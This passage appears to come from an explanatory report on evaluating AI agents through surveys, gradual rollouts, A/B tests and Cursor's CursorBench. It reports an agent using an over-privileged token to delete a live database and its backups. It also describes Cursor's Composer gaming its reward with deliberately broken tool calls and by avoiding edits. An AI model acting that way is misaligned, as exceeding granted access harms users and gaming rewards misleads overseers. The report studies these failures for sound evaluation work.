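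The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% had no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118 for this question. July's had 108, according to Renascence, and some of those may not have had agents either. The respondents were separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, so the fall of 19 points may partly reflect who responded. If both groups had been random samples, the fall would have a margin of error of roughly 12 points, and chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 53% of respondents in August and 44% in July. Plumb points out that the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so their greater presence in August can't explain the whole fall, though other differences between the groups might.

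The figure had risen a month earlier. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), based on 157 enterprises in June, put it at about two-thirds. Readings of 66%, 75% and 56% over three months could mean that enterprises changed their minds in August, or that the survey reached rather different companies each time.

Another question in the survey supports the second explanation. In August, 61% of respondents at organisations that test before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then failed customers within the past 12 months. Renascence gives 49% for July. The two 12-month periods overlap by 11 months, so the same group of companies should have given nearly the same answers both times, though the two percentages may cover slightly different groups of respondents. Neither figure measures how often gates fail, because a company with one such failure in 300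 releases counts the same as a company with one in three.

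## Gradual rollouts and A/B tests on live users

A version that passes the release gate can still fail in ways that the stored tests and the replay did not cover. In a gradual rollout, the team gives the new version to a small share of users first and widens the share if the measures hold. In an A/B test, the team assigns users or tasks at random to two versions and compares the results. A rollout limits the damage from a bad version, while an A/B test measures how much better or worse the new version is. (The refund shop's figures are again invented.)

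### A gradual rollout, step by step

The shop could release a new version of its refund agent like this:

1. Software sends a random 1% of requests, about 100 a week, to the new version. The old version handles the rest.
2. The team watches fast measures, such as crashes, tool errors, tokens per run and refunds above the price of the returned goods. It also watches slower ones, such as how many customers come back. With so few requests, employees can audit every one that the new version closes.
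3. The team waits. Customers need seven days to come back, so a week of requests takes two weeks to judge.
4. A rule written in advance can stop the rollout. One refund to the wrong customer's card is enough, and so are 13 wrong refunds among the first 90 closures.
5. If the rule applies, software sends all new requests to the old version, which the team has kept ready to run. Otherwise the share rises to 10%, 50% and finally 100%, with a wait at each stage.

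A version that fails as often as version A (7.5%) would reach 13 wrong refunds only about 2% of the time, while version B, which gets 15.6% of its closures wrong, would reach 13 about two-thirds of the time. If B stayed below 13, an audit of 400 closures at the 10% stage would almost certainly reveal its higher failure rate.

Returning to the old version is harder when requests are still in progress. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe a similar problem at Cursor when users switch models mid-conversation. The second model inherits a history full of tool calls that it may not be able to make. The shop can avoid this by letting the new version finish its open requests or, if the fault is serious, by handing them to employees.

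#### Rare failures at a small share

Sending only a small share of requests to the new version at first protects most customers, but it also makes rare failures hard to find. At a 1% share, the new version handles 100 requests a week, so the shop should expect to see a failure that occurs once in 1,000 requests only once every ten weeks.

| Share of requests | Requests per week | Expected failures per week | Time needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
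|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.1 | 30 weeks |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 3 weeks |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5 | about 4 days |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10 | about 2 days |

After two weeks at 1%, the chance that the failure has happened even once is only 18%, and someone still has to notice it. Staying at 1% for 30 weeks is hardly practical. For rare failures that the team can imagine, it is much quicker to invent many risky cases offline, as the shop did with its 300 orders from customers with two cards. For failures the team can't imagine, the shop has to keep monitoring after the full release.

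#### What the old version cannot undo

Rolling back to the old version does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email or a payment, and some actions do a great deal of harm the first time they happen. *Evaluation-First*, a commentary on Cursor's methods, describes an incident at the company PocketOS in April 2026. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor hit a credential mismatch in a test environment. It found an access token with broader rights than the task needed and used it to delete the live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The hosting company, Railway, restored the data from its own disaster backups. A gradual rollout would have made such an accident less likely to hit any particular customer, but would not have reduced the harm to a customer it did hit.

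The shop therefore needs safeguards within each run for irreversible actions. It could hold the new version's payments for an hour, cap their size, or require an employee's approval during the first stage. A delay may prompt customers to ask where their money is, so the return rate from that stage can't be compared with the usual one.

*Evaluation-First* also recommends measuring separately whether an agent stops when its authority is unclear, because a completion rate only rewards it for carrying on.

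### What an A/B test adds

If a rollout compares this week's new version with last week's old one, a change in the requests can look like a change in the agent. Running both versions in the same week and splitting requests between them at random removes this problem, apart from chance differences. With an even split of the shop's traffic, each version gets 5,000 requests a week. Customers come back after 3.4% of all requests with version A and about 6.6% with B, and roughly 700 requests per version are enough to detect that difference reliably. Detecting B's two-point lead in correct closures would take about 7,400 requests per version, even if the shop could see which closures were correct.

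As with completion rates, the shop should divide by all the requests it assigned to a version, including escalations.

#### Assigning users or tasks

If the shop assigns each request separately, the same customer may meet both versions. A customer whom B overpaid on Monday may be less inclined to complain about A on Thursday, which makes A look better than it is. Assigning each customer to one version avoids this, but requests from one customer tend to resemble each other and so carry less information. If each customer sends *m* requests and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the useful sample size is

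number of requests / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

If each customer makes five requests and the correlation between requests from the same customer is 0.2, 5,000 requests give about as much information as 2,800 independent ones. Few people return five things in a week, so it matters little for the shop whether the test assigns by customer or by request. The choice matters more for a coding agent, because developers use it all day and learn how it behaves, so assigning by user is usually safer.

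#### Late outcomes and changing habits

Long tasks can distort a comparison if the team counts only finished runs. The hardest runs often finish last, so a slow version may look good early on because its worst cases are still running. The team can avoid this by selecting runs by start date, waiting for all of them, and counting any run still unfinished after a set time limit as a failure.

Users also adapt to an agent, as the rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests. A developer who has just received a new version may still write instructions that suited the old one, so the difference between versions in the first week may later shrink or grow. Keeping a small random group on the old version for a few months after the release would show whether the difference lasts.

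#### Shared resources

Both versions of the refund agent escalate requests to the same employees, who can handle 1,800 a week. With A alone, the queue grows by 200 requests a week. In an even split, A escalates 1,000 requests a week and B escalates 500, so the employees keep up and customers of both versions have the same short wait. The test would find no difference in waiting time, although switching entirely from A to B would remove the queue. The shop could instead alternate between the versions by week, but the queue from an A week would spill over into the next B week.

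### Looking at the results before the end

An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when two versions are equally good and the team checks the results once, at a sample size it chose in advance. If the shop checks every day for ten days and stops at the first significant difference, that chance rises to about 19%. But if the team waits ten days to check, it may leave a harmful version running.

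One method that lets the shop check the results continuously works like a bet. The shop assigns each customer to A or B with equal probability and starts a score at 1. Each time a customer comes back about a closed request, the shop multiplies the score by 4/3 if B served them and by 2/3 if A did.

If the versions are equally good, a returning customer is equally likely to come from either, and the average multiplier is ½ × 4/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone looks at it. The shop can therefore check after every returning customer and withdraw B if the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

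After 30 returning customers, 20 from B and 10 from A, the score is (4/3)²⁰ × (2/3)¹⁰ = 5.5, and the test continues. If the split were 22 to 8, the score would be 21.9 and the shop would stop the test. At the two versions' true return rates, the test needs about 60 returning customers on average before it stops, or about four days of requests with 10% of customers on each version.

These multipliers suit a test in which B's customers come back twice as often as A's. If they came back only 10% more often, the score would tend to fall. To detect that difference, the shop would need multipliers much closer to 1 and more than 2,500 returning customers. It has to choose the multipliers before the test, based on the smallest difference it cares about.

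### PULSE: A/B tests with predicted ratings

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) ran A/B tests on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with more than 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. Their method, PULSE, is meant to help researchers learn more from each test when few users rate the agent. Several of the researchers work for the company behind OpenHands. The team first released the study in 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

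Whenever the agent stopped working, the chat window displayed a prompt to rate it from one to five stars. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, 1,747 in total, with a mean of 4.07 stars. The researchers then trained a model to predict the missing ratings from 15 features of a session, including the user's mood, the number of messages, the kind of task, signs of failure such as insufficient testing, and whether anyone pushed the code (sent it to the shared repository). They combined the real and predicted ratings using prediction-powered inference, the same method the refund shop uses to combine its grader with a human audit.

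The team ran four comparisons to test three design choices: which language model the agent used (tested in two comparisons), whether users saw the agent's plan, and how long the agent's history could grow before software condensed it. The table gives the change in satisfaction, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Change | Plain A/B test | With predicted ratings | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
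| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) | 26% |
| Plan hidden to plan shown | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) | 65% |
| Different memory limit | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) | 5.5% |

The intervals were about 40% narrower on average with the predictions, and two results were significant only when the predictions were used. This gain is surprisingly large because the predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, which by the usual formula would narrow an interval by about 4%. Narrowing an interval by 65% would require a correlation above 0.9. A simpler model with a correlation of 0.24 narrowed the intervals by 3% to 6%, roughly as the formula implies.

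Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to how well the predictor explained the sessions in each test. Alternatively, the better-performing predictor may have been trained on some of the ratings it was predicting, which would make the intervals too narrow. The fall in satisfaction with GPT-5 is the most reliable finding because it also appeared in the plain test.

#### Where users and benchmarks disagreed

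GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users were more satisfied with Claude in four of the seven matching kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Satisfaction, GPT-5 against Claude | Benchmark score, GPT-5 against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |
| Web research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |

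Across the seven kinds of task, the correlation between the two differences was −0.18, compared with 0.66 for the two Claude models. Seven data points are too few to establish either correlation, and the paper presents the comparison as exploratory. Its published percentages imply only 133 rated sessions with GPT-5, so there were at most a few dozen for each kind of task.

Users' behaviour supports GPT-5's lower ratings. They sent an average of 13.5 messages per session with GPT-5 and 19.2 with Claude, and code was pushed in 45% of GPT-5 sessions and 61% of Claude sessions. Chen and colleagues interpret these differences as users giving up earlier with GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 seemed to misunderstand users less often, in 18% of sessions compared with 28% for Claude. This difference may partly reflect the method, because a language model identified misunderstandings from users' messages, and users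 who leave early write fewer messages in which they could complain.

#### What satisfaction leaves out

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a rating may not capture the quality of the work, and suggest adding measures such as whether the agent resolved the issue. For example, a developer who gives five stars when the agent stops doesn't yet know whether the code will still work after a month of use. Users who gave ratings also sent more messages than those who didn't, so the ratings may miss users who gave up quickly.

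Even experienced developers can misjudge how much a tool helped them. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) recounts a 2025 trial by METR in which developers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, although they had been 19% slower. The trial used early-2025 tools, and a larger second round found no significant difference in speed. Users also rated OpenAI's sycophantic update well. A team that runs A/B tests on user satisfaction should therefore also measure the work itself.

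### Cursor's combined process

Cursor uses an offline test set, CursorBench, together with live experiments. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains how the company builds the test set. When a Cursor engineer commits code that an agent wrote, a tool called Cursor Blame traces it back to the engineer's original request. The request becomes a task, with the committed code as a known solution. Many tasks come from the company's private code, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Cursor replaces tasks every few months and uses agents to grade the results.

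The requests stay as short and vague as the engineers wrote them. Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* describes one task that consists of an error report and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, which tests whether the agent challenges the user's assumption. When Claude Fable 5 scored suspiciously well, Cursor's staff read its traces to make sure it was not cheating.

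Cursor tracks speed, tokens, tool calls and cache hits in live use, but relies on two other measures for quality. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's project after a fixed time. For the second, a language model judges from the user's next message whether they were satisfied. Moving on to another feature is probably a sign of satisfaction, and pasting in an error report is probably a sign of dissatisfaction. Both measures have gaps. For example, bad code can survive because nobody looked at it again.

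#### How well the tests and live measures agree

Jain reports that CursorBench rankings match the live measures more closely than public benchmarks do. The evidence is a chart that gives no correlation coefficient, and *Evaluation-First* points out that Cursor has not published its Keep Rates or the sizes of its A/B tests. The claim is plausible because the tasks resemble users' work, but outsiders cannot tell how strong the agreement is.

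Cursor reported that searching code by meaning instead of by exact words raised accuracy by 12.5%, and that users kept more code and sent fewer dissatisfied requests. In another live test, a more expensive model for summarising long conversations made almost no difference to quality, so Cursor shelved it.

According to AI Engineer, a conference for developers, users liked the speed of an early Cursor model but did not find it capable enough for daily work. In response, the team built a test called CursorBench from its own repositories, aiming for a model that its own developers would choose every day.

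Live measures can also be unreliable, especially when a model learns from them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its own model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Each version must first pass CursorBench and other tests. In A/B tests, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These measures resemble the reactions the model learned from, so they are weaker evidence than an independent measure would be.

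Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor began counting broken calls as failures, and changed the reward when monitoring showed that the model was editing less and less.

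#### The objection to a private test

Cursor sells access to the models it ranks, including its own, and outsiders cannot check the tasks or the grading. The conflict of interest grew in August 2026, when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). The analyst firm IDC (2026) notes that SpaceX now controls both Cursor and the Grok models. The research group Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench scores, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they are not an independent check.

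The current results do not look like crude favouritism. Gemini and Claude models lead Cursor's list, and Grok 4.7's best entry, at extra-high effort, ranks 22nd of 53. On the previous version of the test, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 ranked 73rd of 81, though many of its rivals were newer.

Less deliberate distortions are harder to rule out. Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that a copy of its code had accidentally entered that model's training data, giving the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor left the score out of the announcement and removed the data for future models. Task choices also affect results. After Cursor revised some tasks and lengthened the time limit in CursorBench 4.1, Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort fell from 39.2% to 34.3%, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, whose score barely changed.

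Cursor also spends weeks adapting its harness to each new model, so the scores apply to a model inside Cursor, which is what Cursor needs to know for its own releases. A buyer who uses another harness should treat the ranking as one piece of evidence and also test the models on their own work. Cursor could answer much of the objection by publishing live results for each model, with sample sizes, beside the CursorBench scores.

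### Choosing a method

| | Offline tests | Replay | Gradual rollout | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to hours | Hours to days | Days to weeks | Usually weeks |
| Realism | Limited to the stored cases | Real requests, but partly simulated tools and replies | Real work and real users | Real work and real users |
| Exposure of users | None | None, though it reuses their data | Few at first, then everyone | Everyone assigned to the new version |
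| Sensitivity to small changes | Good only with many tasks | Good with many requests and a faithful environment | Poor at small shares | Good with large groups and prompt outcomes |
| Ability to find unknown failures | Poor | Fair, if they occur on past requests | Good for common failures, slow for rare ones | Good if they affect a measure the team watches |

A team can check a repair for a known fault mostly with offline tests. For example, if the order tool now lists item prices, the team can run the toaster test and similar tests to find out within minutes whether the repair works, and a short rollout can catch unexpected problems. A new model or a rewritten instruction can change the agent's behaviour on any request, so the team should also replay ordinary traffic before the rollout.

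An A/B test is worth the time when the answer depends on how people react, for example to Claude Code's lower effort setting or to a refund agent that offers store credit first. A cheaper model that should be just as good needs a large replay and then an A/B test, because a small loss of quality could cost more than the model saves on tokens.

A new kind of work, such as warranty claims, has no past traffic to replay, so the shop has to start with invented cases and a slow rollout in which employees check every claim. A new tool that can move money or delete records needs the same precautions, plus limits on what it can do, because even with 1% of traffic the first mistake may be permanent.
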